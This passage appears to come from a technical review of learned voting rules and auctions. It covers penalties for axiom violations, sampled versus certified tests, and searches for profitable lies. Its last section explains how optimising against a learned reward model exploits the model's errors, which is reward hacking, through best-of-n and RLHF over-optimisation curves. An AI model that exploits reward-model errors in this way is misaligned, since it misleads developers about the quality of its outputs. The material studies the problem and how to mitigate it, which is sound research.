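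−w₁ · ln p − w₂ · ln(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = w₁/(w₁ + w₂). With w₁ = 1.1 and w₂ = 1, p is 0.52 and the alternative wins. With w₁ = 0.9, p is 0.47 and it loses. The value of p changes gradually with the weights, but the decision flips at the threshold.

Hornischer and Terzopoulou add their penalties together, but the sum weights the axioms unequally. The anonymity formula averages over its N samples, while the independence formula sums over them, so doubling the number of sampled pairs doubles the weight of independence. The no-winner penalty cannot exceed 0.5, whereas the Condorcet penalty has no upper limit. The weighting also depends on the distribution of profiles, because an axiom that rarely applies contributes little to the total.

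The effect of the choice is visible when they train the averaged word-embedding network for longer, in rounds of 20,000 steps:

| Round | Condorcet | Independence | Average of the five axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.5% | 46.0% | 88.7% |
| 1 | 100% | 38.5% | 87.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 34.8% | 87.0% |
| 3, with an independence penalty | 100% | 31.8% | 86.3% |

More training on the Condorcet and Pareto penalties produced a perfect Condorcet score but lowered the independence score, which at first had no penalty. That score fell again in the last round, even though the round added a penalty for violating independence. This drop is within sampling error, and the learning rate changed between rounds, so the results don't show that the penalty caused it. But the average score was highest at the start, when the network had trained least.

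Whether round 0 or round 1 produced the better rule depends on how much the Condorcet principle matters. Someone who requires it should prefer round 1, while someone who weights all five axioms equally should prefer round 0. Hornischer and Terzopoulou choose their penalties to maximize overall axiom satisfaction, so their choice also depends on how they weight the axioms in the final score.

### Voters who gain by staying home

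*DeepVoting* (Matone, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2024) uses a penalty to repair networks that have already learned a voting rule. The penalty targets the no-show paradox, in which a voter gets a better result by staying home than by voting. A rule that never allows this satisfies the participation axiom.

Their networks output a lottery, which gives each candidate a probability of winning. The probabilities add up to 1, so electing nobody is impossible. Instead of individual ballots, the networks take tables of counts as input, such as how many voters prefer one candidate to another or rank a candidate in a given position. These counts do not depend on the order of the ballots, which makes the networks anonymous by design. The tables have the same size for any number of voters, so the same network can process a profile with one voter missing.

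Matone and colleagues compare two lotteries for a voter by adding up the probabilities from the voter's favourite candidate downwards. Suppose a voter ranks A first, B second and C third. These candidates win with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 if the voter votes, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 if the voter stays home. The running totals are 0.5, 0.8 and 1 for voting, and 0.6, 0.8 and 1 for staying home. The voter does better by staying home, and the largest shortfall from voting is 0.1. The penalty for a profile is the largest such shortfall over all voters.

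Matone and colleagues first trained networks to imitate known rules on profiles with 44 voters and 11 candidates. They then continued training for 40 passes through 1,056 profiles, minimizing the sum of the participation penalty and the rule loss, which measures the distance from the known rule's lottery. This took about 12 hours per network, compared with about four for the original training, because every profile requires 44 more runs, each with a different voter removed. The table shows the averages on 1,056 new profiles.

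| Input | Target rule | Rule loss, before → after | Participation penalty, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three tables | Copeland | 0.000 → 0.005 | 0.222 → 0.000 |
| All three tables | Schulze | 0.030 → 0.027 | 0.215 → 0.000 |
| All three tables | Plurality | 0.001 → 0.029 | 0.071 → 0.000 |
| All three tables | Instant runoff | 0.163 → 0.163 | 0.000 → 0.000 |
| Pairwise counts | Borda | 0.009 → 0.162 | 0.296 → 0.000 |
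| Pairwise majorities | Copeland | 0.000 → 0.023 | 0.261 → 0.144 |

The most impressive result is for Copeland with all three tables. If the rule loss is an average over the 11 candidates, as its size suggests, fine-tuning removed the measured penalty while moving only about 3% of the probability to other candidates. The resulting network cannot always elect the Condorcet winner and also never allow the paradox, because, as Matone and colleagues note, these two properties are incompatible when there are at least four candidates and 12 voters. But they also cite a finding that the paradox occurs on only about 4% of profiles, so a rule could avoid it most of the time by changing few results.

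Other rows suggest another way to satisfy an axiom trivially. A network that returns the same lottery for every set of ballots has no participation penalty, because abstaining changes nothing. With 11 equally strong candidates and a single winner, such a network would have a rule loss of 20/121, or 0.165. After fine-tuning, the networks that learned Borda, Plurality, Schulze and Maximin from pairwise counts all have almost exactly this loss. Matone and colleagues suggest that pairwise counts suit the participation penalty but are too complex for learning many rules. A simpler explanation is that these networks stopped responding to the ballots. The instant-runoff network, whose rule loss was 0.163 before fine-tuning, probably never learned to respond to them.

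The printed definition of the penalty also compares the two lotteries in the wrong order. As written, the penalty is zero when staying home is at least as good as voting, and positive when voting helps the voter. If the code has the same reversal, ignoring the ballots is an obvious way to lower the penalty.

In one result consistent with this explanation, a network that received only position counts learned Plurality with a rule loss of 0.0 but had a participation penalty of 0.247, even though no voter can gain by staying home under Plurality. Alternatively, the penalty may arise because the network behaves differently with 43 voters than with the 44 it trained on. Counting how often each voter actually gains by staying home would help decide between the explanations and would show whether the Copeland result is real.

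### Penalties compared with built-in guarantees

Building an axiom into the architecture worked better than penalising violations in every comparison that Hornischer and Terzopoulou's results allow. The word-embedding network is always anonymous, while the two penalised networks were anonymous on 78% and 85% of profiles. It was also the smallest of the three, with about 46,000 parameters, and trained in about two hours, compared with five and a half for the perceptron and six for the convolutional network.

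Averaging the model's outputs over all relabellings raised its mean axiom score by 5.9 points, and 5.5 of those points came directly from making it neutral. Most of its lead over the plain networks therefore comes from symmetries that hold regardless of the penalties.

Averaging also improved compliance with axioms that it does not guarantee. It raised the perceptron's anonymity from 77.8% to 89.2% and the convolutional network's from 85.2% to 92.2%, perhaps because the mean of 120 outputs depends less on any one of them. The random mix of relabellings and reshufflings, which had left the perceptron short of both symmetries, also left the convolutional network short of anonymity, at only 86.0%.

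Pareto optimality and the Condorcet principle do not need penalties either, since a program can check both from a single profile. A decoder could elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, as Black's rule does. Otherwise it could remove every alternative that all voters rank below the same other alternative, then elect the remaining one with the highest score, or all that tie for it. At least one alternative always remains, so the no-winner penalty would also be unnecessary. With an anonymous and neutral network, the decoder would satisfy four of the five axioms on every profile. Hornischer and Terzopoulou did not test such a decoder, and its effect on the fifth axiom, independence, is unknown.

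Researchers have used another alternative to smooth penalties for electing committees. An exhaustive search finds the committees that break the fewest axioms, and a network then learns to imitate these choices. The search counts violations directly instead of using a smooth substitute, but the network can still fail to learn to satisfy the axioms behind the examples, as it can when imitating any other rule.

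A penalty would be most useful for the independence axiom, because no architecture can guarantee independence together with anonymity and Pareto optimality. But the network with the best scores was trained without an independence penalty, and the networks trained with one did no better on independence.

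## Testing an axiom with samples and searches

The axiom scores of the penalised networks come from 400 random profiles per axiom. An axiom covers every profile, but testing a finished network this way checks only the sampled ones. If the axiom also compares each profile with others, a developer must sample those comparisons or search for one that breaks the axiom.

### What a clean sample proves

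Suppose that, on every profile, a rule breaks neutrality under 5 of the 5,040 possible relabellings of seven alternatives, or about 0.1%. A test that tries 50 random relabellings of a profile has a 95% chance (0.999^50) of finding no violation. Over 400 profiles, the test would find violations on about 20, so the rule would score 95% on neutrality although it breaks the axiom on every profile. With seven alternatives, a developer can try all 5,040 relabellings and establish whether the rule breaks neutrality on that profile. An exhaustive test is impossible for anonymity, because the voters can be ordered in far too many ways.

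Sampling more profiles lowers the violation rate a rule could plausibly have, but it doesn't show that the rule never violates the axiom. If 400 profiles show no violations, the true rate could still be 0.75%, since a rule with that rate passes such a test 5% of the time. With 25,000 profiles, the corresponding limit is 0.012%. But 50 voters can rank seven alternatives in about 10^185 ways, and 0.012% of that is about 10^181 profiles.

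### How the ballots determine the rate

Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2026), in *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, measured violation rates for rules that elect a committee of k winners. They write A(P, c) = 1 if committee c breaks axiom A on profile P, and 0 otherwise. For a rule F, a set of profiles 𝒫 and a set of axioms 𝒜, the violation rate is

(1 / (|𝒜| · |𝒫|)) · Σ_A Σ_P A(P, F(P))

The measure is the share of all checks that the rule fails. The 13 axioms checked each concern a single profile and its committee, so the measure does not cover anonymity or neutrality.

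The denominator of the violation rate includes profiles to which an axiom doesn't apply. For example, one of the 13 axioms, strong unanimity, requires that if all voters rank the same k alternatives at the top, those alternatives win. Committees chosen at random violate it on only 7.1% of profiles, because voters rarely agree that much. Hornischer and Terzopoulou leave out profiles to which an axiom doesn't apply.

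How often an axiom applies depends on how the tester draws the profiles. If 50 voters rank the candidates uniformly at random, a sample contains almost no tests of strong unanimity or Pareto optimality, because both apply only when all voters share a preference. If all ballots are identical, every profile tests strong unanimity, but the test is easy. A rule that elects the top k candidates of one randomly chosen voter then violates none of the 13 axioms, even though it ignores every other voter.

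Caiata and colleagues sampled ballots from 17 distributions, including uniformly random ballots, ballots clustered around a reference ranking, spatial models, identical ballots and a mixture of the others. Most rules had higher violation rates on highly structured profiles, where the axioms impose more requirements. On uniformly random ballots, support is spread so evenly that even the worst committee violates few axioms.

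Two distributions can allow the same ballots but give them very different probabilities. Ballots are single-peaked if the alternatives lie on a line and each voter, on either side of their favourite, prefers nearer alternatives to farther ones. With seven alternatives, Conitzer's single-peaked distribution makes each alternative equally likely to be a voter's favourite, while Walsh's makes all 64 single-peaked rankings equally likely. The middle alternative comes first in 20 of those rankings and each end alternative in only one, so under Walsh's distribution voters' favourites cluster in the middle.

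A committee of k members violates local stability if at least n/k of the n voters all prefer the same outside candidate to every member. In the extended version of their paper, Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025) report that many rules often violate this axiom under Conitzer's distribution but not under Walsh's. This is likely because voters cluster under Walsh's distribution, which leaves fewer large groups far from the committee.

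### Classical committee rules and a trained network

The table shows violation rates for seven alternatives and 50 voters, averaged over all distributions and committee sizes. Each test used 25,000 profiles. In a Condorcet committee, every member beats every non-member by majority. Under Dummett's condition, if at least ℓ·n/k voters have the same ℓ alternatives at the top, those alternatives must win.

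| Rule | All 13 axioms | Condorcet committee | Dummett's condition | Local stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest violations possible | 0.9% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 5.9% |
| Trained network | 1.7% | 1.5% | 6.1% | 9.2% |
| Borda | 2.1% | 12.5% | 4.4% | 5.6% |
| Bloc | 3.9% | 25.4% | 8.0% | 10.6% |
| Single transferable vote | 4.8% | 44.2% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Chamberlin–Courant | 19.5% | 75.6% | 30.8% | 30.1% |
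| Random committee | 23.7% | 84.5% | 32.6% | 41.9% |

Borda here elects the k candidates with the highest Borda scores, and Bloc elects the k that appear most often in voters' top k. The single transferable vote transfers the votes a winner does not need to other candidates and eliminates weak candidates. Chamberlin–Courant chooses the committee that includes at least one of the top k choices of as many voters as possible.

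Chamberlin–Courant violates Dummett's condition, a proportionality axiom, seven times as often as Borda, even though researchers have described it as a proportional rule. Part of its high rate comes from tie-breaking. When all ballots are identical, electing the candidate everyone ranks first is enough to satisfy every voter under this rule, so an alphabetical tie-break fills the other seats.

For each profile, Caiata and colleagues searched all committees for the one that broke the fewest axioms. They then trained the network to predict that committee from the same kinds of tables that Matone and colleagues used. Training minimised the average absolute difference between the network's outputs and the target committee, coded as ones and zeros. The k candidates with the highest outputs won.

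Averaged over all 13 axioms, the network has a lower failure rate than every classical rule tested, but its lead over Borda comes largely from the Condorcet axiom. Without that axiom, the average failure rate is 1.7% for the network and 1.3% for Borda. The average also counts related failures more than once, because some of the axioms imply others.

Caiata and colleagues also trained networks on just the six axioms that together imply the rest. These networks did worse on those six axioms (6.9%) than the networks trained on all 13 (2.8%). The researchers suggest that the simpler axioms give the network useful extra information, although the six-axiom networks were also trained on fewer distributions.

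Simpler methods can also achieve low violation rates. Seven alternatives form at most 35 committees of any given size, so a program can search them exhaustively, although some of the axioms are slow to check. Caiata and colleagues also adjusted the points that Borda gives to each position, which produces a list of seven numbers that anyone can read, unlike a network. With four winners, this lowered the violation rate from 3.0% to 2.5% on one mixture of distributions.

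On real ballots from PrefLib, the networks trained on the mixture lost their advantage:

| Alternatives | Network | Borda | One random voter's top k | Random committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.1% | 1.5% | 10.4% | 25.5% |
| 6 | 11.7% | 2.3% | 11.0% | 19.2% |
| 7 | 10.2% | 3.0% | 9.1% | 30.3% |

Caiata and colleagues say that the network generalises well, and compare it with random committees. But Borda breaks far fewer axioms than the network, and with six or seven alternatives even following one random voter does slightly better. The real data contain only 15, 19 and 22 profiles for the three sizes, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the network and Borda is large at all three.

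### Average case and worst case

Caiata and colleagues argue that the usual yes-or-no analysis hides real differences between rules. For example, every rule fails the worst-case test for local stability, because on some profiles every committee violates it. But the single transferable vote violates it on 0.1% of profiles, compared with 42% for random committees. Where axioms conflict, as in Arrow's theorem, a low violation rate may also be the best any rule can achieve.

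Defenders of worst-case analysis reply that a violation rate depends as much on the tester's ballots as on the rule, and the PrefLib results show how quickly the rate can change when the ballots do. Elections also differ from random draws because voters and candidates can look for a failure that benefits them. A failure on one random profile in a million is still a practical problem if two voters can cause it by changing their ballots. An and Du criticize both approaches. They argue that universal guarantees can rule out mechanisms that work well on realistic data, yet still fail when people behave in ways the theory did not assume.

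The choice of test therefore depends largely on whether anyone can benefit from a violation. An average over samples is informative when the concern is that a rule occasionally selects an unrepresentative committee. When an axiom protects against manipulation, the test needs to estimate how much a person could gain by looking for a violation, which requires a search.

### Searching for profitable lies

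Such searches are most developed for learned auctions. Each bidder reports how much they value each item, and the auction decides who gets what and how much each bidder pays. A bidder's utility is the value of the items they receive minus their payment. The axiom is strategyproofness, which requires that no bidder can increase their utility by lying about their values, whatever the others bid.

The violation is called regret. If bidder i has true values vᵢ and the others bid v₋ᵢ, then

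regretᵢ(v) = max_b uᵢ(b, v₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ)

where b ranges over every possible bid. Suppose an item is worth 0.8 to a bidder and a rival bids 0.5. If the winner pays their own bid, honesty wins the item but yields a utility of 0, whereas a bid just above 0.5 yields almost 0.3. Regret is therefore 0.3. If the winner pays the second-highest bid, honesty already yields 0.3 and regret is 0.

In 1981, Roger Myerson found the auction that maximises revenue for a single item. The best strategyproof auction is still unknown even for two bidders and two items, so researchers train neural networks to design one. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (Curry, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known design, RegretNet, which Dütting and colleagues introduced in 2019. The network takes all the bids and returns each bidder's payment and chance of winning each item. Its structure ensures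 that it never allocates an item twice and never charges honest bidders more than their expected winnings are worth to them.

The algorithm enforces strategyproofness only through training, and *Auction learning as a two-player game* (2020) writes out the loop. The algorithm draws bidders' true values at random and gives each bidder a false bid. It improves that bid by gradient ascent, repeating the step

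b ← b + γ · ∇_b uᵢ(b, v₋ᵢ)

where γ is the step size. It then changes the network's parameters slightly to lower the loss

−Σ pᵢ + Σ λᵢ · regretᵢ + (ρ/2) · (Σ regretᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is bidder i's payment, so the first term rewards revenue. The algorithm raises the weights λ and ρ from time to time, which increases the penalty on regret.

The loss uses the regret that the search finds, which can be less than the true regret. In the pay-your-bid auction above, suppose the search starts at the honest bid of 0.8 with γ = 0.001. Lowering the bid slightly reduces the payment by the same amount, so each step lowers the bid by 0.001. After 100 steps the bid is 0.7 and the search has found a regret of 0.1. It needs about 300 steps to find the full 0.3. A search that starts at a bid of 0.3 never moves and finds no regret, because that bid loses and changing it slightly makes no difference.

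Finding a profitable lie proves that an auction is not strategyproof, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it is. Training can weaken that evidence further, because it lowers the regret that the search finds. A network can do this by removing profitable lies or by leaving them where the search does not reach.

### How far the estimates fall short

*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) kept trained auction networks fixed and varied only the search. ALGnet, a successor to RegretNet, came with a search that uses 300 random starting bids and 300 steps of size 0.001. The table shows ALGnet's average regret with three bidders and ten items, each worth between 0 and 1 to each bidder.

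| Steps from each of 300 starts | Average regret | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00014 | 0.6 hours |
| 300 (the original setting) | 0.00156 | 2.0 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.00463 | 6.3 hours |
| 2,000 | 0.00467 | 13.9 hours |

The original setting thus found a third of the regret that the longest search found.

You et al. also designed a better search. For each item, it tries 1,000 possible bids while keeping the bids on the other items honest. With ten items that takes 10,000 trials, whereas trying every combination would take 10^30. The best lie about a single item gives a guaranteed lower bound on regret. For ALGnet this bound averages 0.00217, which proves that the original estimate of 0.00156 was too low. The search then combines the best lies for the separate items, uses them as starting points for gradient ascent and, for some networks, adds random variations.

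| Network (3 bidders, 10 items) | Regret, original search | Regret, new search | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 5.54 |
| ALGnet | 0.0016 | 0.0047 | 5.55 |
| RegretFormer | 0.0052 | 0.3658 | 6.18 |

RegretFormer appeared to earn 11% more than the other two networks with little regret. Under the better search, a bidder gains on average more than a third of an item's maximum value by lying. You et al. conclude that RegretFormer probably earned the extra revenue by being less strategyproof. The revenue figure assumes honest bids, so the auction may not earn that much if bidders lie. The problem also appears in small auctions with two bidders and two items, where the measured regret of one version of RegretFormer rose more than 400-fold, from 0.00004 to 0.018.

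RegretFormer's original search used a single starting point and large steps of 0.1, but more computation alone would not have exposed the problem. RegretNet's search, with 1,000 starts and 2,000 steps of the same size, raised the regret estimate only to 0.011. ALGnet's search, which is much shorter but takes smaller steps, raised it to 0.144. On RegretNet, however, the smaller steps found only a quarter of the regret that RegretNet's own search found, so a search that works well on one network can work poorly on another.

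*Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022), which introduced RegretFormer, had checked for this kind of error by testing RegretFormer with lies found for two other networks. It found no evidence of underestimated regret. But a lie that exploits one network may not exploit another, so the check could easily miss weaknesses specific to RegretFormer. You et al. describe such checks as necessary but not sufficient.

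Their own regret figures for large auctions are not exact either. Their benchmark, a search with 1,000 starts and 2,000 steps on ALGnet with five bidders and ten items, took 217 hours and found a regret of 0.00524. The new search found 0.00525 in 1.2 hours, so the benchmark had missed some regret too. They could compare the estimates with an exhaustive search only in auctions with two items, and even that search used a grid of bids 0.001 apart.

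### Certificates

A certificate replaces the search with a proof. Curry and colleagues use the fact that a network with ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero, is built from linear pieces. They describe each unit by a set of constraints. If x is the unit's input, between known bounds l < 0 and u > 0, and y is its output, these are

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ u·δ,  y ≤ x − l·(1 − δ),  δ = 0 or 1

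With δ = 1, the constraints force y = x, and with δ = 0 they force y = 0. A mixed-integer programming solver can then find the bid that maximises a bidder's utility and prove that no other bid does better.

This method does not work on RegretNet itself, because RegretNet uses smooth functions that such a program cannot represent exactly. Curry and colleagues replaced them with piecewise linear functions, then compared the gradient search with the exact answer. In their nine tests, the average regret found by the gradient search was between 53% and 84% of the average certified regret. The two averages come from different random profiles, but the gradient search's average was lower in every test. Average certified regret was low, at most 0.019, but a few profiles had a regret of about 0.1.

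For one bidder and two items, the theoretical maximum revenue of a strategyproof auction is 0.55. The learned auctions earned between 0.57 and 0.59, which was possible only because they were not quite strategyproof. The violation could therefore be detected from revenue alone, but this maximum is known in very few settings.

Each certificate covers one bidder at one profile of true values. It replaces the search over lies, but the profiles are still sampled, so an uncertified profile may still have high regret. The method also scales poorly with the number of items. With two bidders, a certificate took between 2 and 17 seconds on average for two items and 161 seconds for three. The auctions where You and colleagues found the largest errors had ten items, far more than these tests covered.

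A solver can certify a whole auction if the auction sells a single item. Such an auction is strategyproof if raising a winning bid never loses the item and the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. With that payment rule, the solver only has to look for a winning bid that loses when raised. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) reports such checks on ten auctions, each taking between 21 and 100 minutes. The auctions' allocation networks had two hidden layers of 50 units. If a check fails, the developer can add the counterexample to the training data and try again.

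### Networks that manipulate elections

In an election, one voter's best lie is much easier to search for. With seven alternatives, a voter has only 5,039 false rankings, and a program can try them all. By Gibbard's theorem, if a deterministic rule has at least three possible winners and is not a dictatorship, some voter can gain by lying on at least one profile. The practical question is how hard such lies are to find, particularly for a voter who does not know how the others will vote.

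Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, trained neural networks to find insincere ballots that benefit the voter. With limited information, the networks learned to manipulate the Borda count profitably but had little success against instant runoff. Yet an ideal manipulator who knows every ballot can gain a good deal under instant runoff too. The networks' failure therefore shows that profitable lies are hard to learn under that rule, but it doesn't show that none exist.

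*Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (Li, Shah and Giusti, 2026) describes a method for training a voting rule and its manipulators together. The method represents an election as a graph that links every voter to every candidate, with the voter's score on each link. A graph neural network applies the same functions to all voters and to all candidates, then gives each candidate a probability of winning. Li and colleagues prove that this makes the rule anonymous and neutral on every profile, whereas the networks that imitated known rules often violated neutrality.

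A second network turns each voter's true utilities into a ballot and learns to maximise that voter's expected utility. The election network learns to maximise total welfare, or another measure of welfare, given these ballots. On average, 20% of voters submit strategic ballots and the rest vote honestly. The strategic voters know either only their own utilities, everyone's utilities, or the result that honest voting would produce.

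Li and colleagues tested the trained rule by freezing it and training new manipulators against it. When voters knew only their own utilities, the new manipulators did no better than the ones from training, and welfare was higher than under a rule trained only on honest ballots. Welfare was also higher when voters knew everyone's utilities. When they knew the honest result, the rule remained partly exploitable.

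The new manipulators had the same design as the old ones, so they may miss the same lies, as successive searches did with RegretFormer. A stronger test would sample profiles with a few candidates and try every ballot from a fixed list for each voter. It would still cover only lies by one voter at a time, and only on those profiles.

### What a certificate for a voting rule would need

In a small election, a developer can check every profile. If the network is anonymous by design, only the number of voters with each ranking matters. With eleven voters, there are then 4,368 different cases for three alternatives. A computer can still run through the roughly 286 million cases for four alternatives, but there are about 3 × 10^15 for five.

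For larger elections, a certificate would need a solver. The solver could check a piecewise-linear network that is anonymous and neutral by design and takes as input the number of voters with each ranking. To certify Pareto optimality, the developer sets the count to zero for every ranking that places y above x, then uses the solver to find the highest possible output for y. If that output is below the threshold for winning, y never wins when everyone prefers x. Neutrality extends the result to every other pair of candidates. The Condorcet principle can be checked the same way, because majorities are sums of the same counts.

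Independence, monotonicity and participation each compare two profiles, so the program would need two copies of the network and constraints linking their ballots. The certificate would also have to state how many voters and alternatives it covers, and include the step that turns the network's outputs into winners. Seven alternatives require 5,040 counts, one for each possible ranking, and it is unknown how long a solver would take.

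An and Du list the certification of learned mechanisms as an open problem, and Li and colleagues leave worst-case guarantees for learned voting rules to future work. The exact guarantees available so far come from how a rule is built. Li and colleagues build in anonymity and neutrality, and they can also guarantee the Condorcet principle by limiting the possible winners to the Smith set, the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside it. These guarantees do not ensure accuracy. When trained to imitate Copeland's rule, their network picked the right winner in 78% of elections with 100 voters and 20 candidates.

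## What happens when a system is optimised against a learned ranking

Developers use a reward model to find or produce the responses with the highest scores, so using it also amounts to searching for its weaknesses. The quality of those responses depends mainly on the scores at the very top of the ranking, and a reward model can be wrong there even if it orders almost every pair correctly.

### Why accuracy says little about the top

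Ranking accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, is the share of response pairs that the model puts in the right order. Suppose a reward model ranks 1,000 responses correctly, except that it puts the worst one first. Only 999 of the 499,500 pairs are in the wrong order, so its accuracy is 99.8%. But a developer who picks the highest-scoring response gets the worst of the 1,000.

In best-of-n selection, the developer samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, so the damage depends on n. If we number the 1,000 candidates by true quality, from 0 for the worst to 999 for the best, and draw n at random, the draw includes the misjudged candidate with probability n/1000. The average quality of the chosen response is n(1000 − n)/(n + 1).

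| Candidates drawn | Average quality of the chosen response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 499.5 |
| 10 | 900 |
| 31 | 939 |
| 100 | 891 |
| 500 | 499 |
| 1,000 | 0 |

Selection helps at first, does no better than chance at 500 candidates, and eventually makes the worst possible choice. The scores and the accuracy are the same in every row.

A much less accurate reward model can be safer. Suppose a model ranks the best 100 of 1,000 candidates correctly and above the rest, but orders the other 900 at random. Its accuracy is only about 59.5%, yet it ranks the best response first in any draw that includes one of the top 100. More than 99% of random draws of 50 do.

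### How selection and training move the outputs

Researchers measure the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new distribution of responses and the original one. For best-of-n, this has an exact formula. Let u be the share of ordinary responses that score lower than a given response. Selection multiplies the probability density of that response by n · u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 draws must all score lower. The average logarithm of this factor over the chosen responses is

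KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This is 1.4 for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. The formula assumes that no two responses tie but otherwise does not depend on the scores, so selecting with a bad reward model moves the distribution as far as selecting with a good one.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself by making responses with above-average scores more likely. Developers often subtract from the score a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. The best policy under that penalty gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(βr), where r is the score and a larger β means a weaker penalty.

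A low average error on ordinary responses is enough only if optimisation does not favour responses with large errors. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as before, so the average error of the chosen response is at most n times the average error over ordinary responses. This bound resembles the one for quantilization and guarantees little when n is large. A limit on the error of every response would be much stronger. If each score is within 0.01 of the truth, the chosen response is within 0.02 of the best candidate for any n, but no test on sampled pairs can establish such a limit.

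Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the reward model's scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, for almost any two accuracy values, there are reward models with those accuracies such that training with the first improves true reward far more slowly than training with the second. A more accurate reward model can therefore be worse to train on. The slower reward model gives similar scores to most of the responses that the language model currently writes, so its scores provide little training signal.

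Some reward model errors even speed up training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a simplified model with one prompt and exact gradients. In the simplest case, training pushes a response up or down at a rate equal to its current probability times the difference between its score and the average score. Suppose a language model gives the best response (worth 1) with probability 1%, a mediocre one (worth 0.6) with probability 50%, and otherwise a useless one (worth 0). The average score is 0.31, so training pushes the best response up at a rate of 0.007 and the mediocre one at 0.145. If a reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response 0, the average drops to 0.01, and only the best response gains probability.

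The same mistake would hurt best-of-n selection. With n = 10, the draw misses the best response 90% of the time, and the scores then don't favour the mediocre response over the useless one. Shang and colleagues developed accuracy measures that weight errors by the harm they do in training. These measures usually predicted RLHF results better than plain accuracy did, but sometimes still predicted them poorly.

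### Over-optimisation curves

The standard experiment comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgements are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and used those labels to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored its outputs with the gold model.

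With d = √KL, the following curves fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The fitted constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. If the peak is at n = 100, the gain would fall to zero at about five million candidates. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

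Gao and colleagues point out that independent Gaussian error in the proxy cannot explain the decline in the gold score, because the gold score would then keep rising with the proxy score. Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence from the original model, although they warn that this may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, so KL divergence cannot be used to compare optimisation pressure across methods.

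The problem also occurs when there is no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve fits methods that train the language model directly on comparisons. The paper used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) made the most detailed recent measurements in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, which asked how much further a developer can optimise with more data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest gold score at any n.

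That peak grew roughly as √ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A fit to ln M was almost as good, at 99.0%, and slightly better than √ln M when the labels were noisy. From 600 to 300,000 comparisons, √ln M rises by only 40%, and ten times more data would add another 9%.

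A simple model explains why the returns are so small. Suppose the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and each response suits a given prompt with probability p. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The best of N such draws is about σ√(2 ln N) above average, and the data say nothing about any other response. Aouad and colleagues prove that if the KL divergence is at most K, the gain cannot exceed

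σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

They conclude that K should grow with ln(pM). For best-of-n, this means n should grow at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

The theory explains why gains stop but not why they reverse. Aouad and colleagues show that the limit is nearly attainable by using a construction in which each proxy score is the expected true reward given the data. In that construction, raising the expected proxy score can never lower the expected true reward, so the declines in experiments must come from proxies that use their data less well. Aouad and colleagues used the gold model to locate each peak, but a developer does not have that model. They did not test human labels or a language model trained on the scores.

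### Penalising unusual responses

One repair is to lower the scores of responses that differ from those the reward model scores reliably. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), Yu, Wu and Block train a second network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary responses. A large prediction error indicates an unusual response, so they subtract a multiple of that error from each response's score before selecting one.

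They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks). The true goal was a correct answer, so they needed no gold model. The table gives the highest percentage of correct answers at any n, followed by the percentage at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
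| Score alone | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Score minus penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty prevents most of the decline on GSM8K, the only one of the three tests that supplied training data for the second network. On the other two, the best method ignores the reward model's score and picks the most typical response. The reward model evidently ranked responses poorly on those tests, and the penalty helped partly by reducing the ranking's influence.

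Another approach, soft best-of-n, picks a candidate at random but favours those with higher scores. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports only modest benefits for robot control with 75 candidates. No single degree of randomness was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations of the robot's constraints under every type of error.

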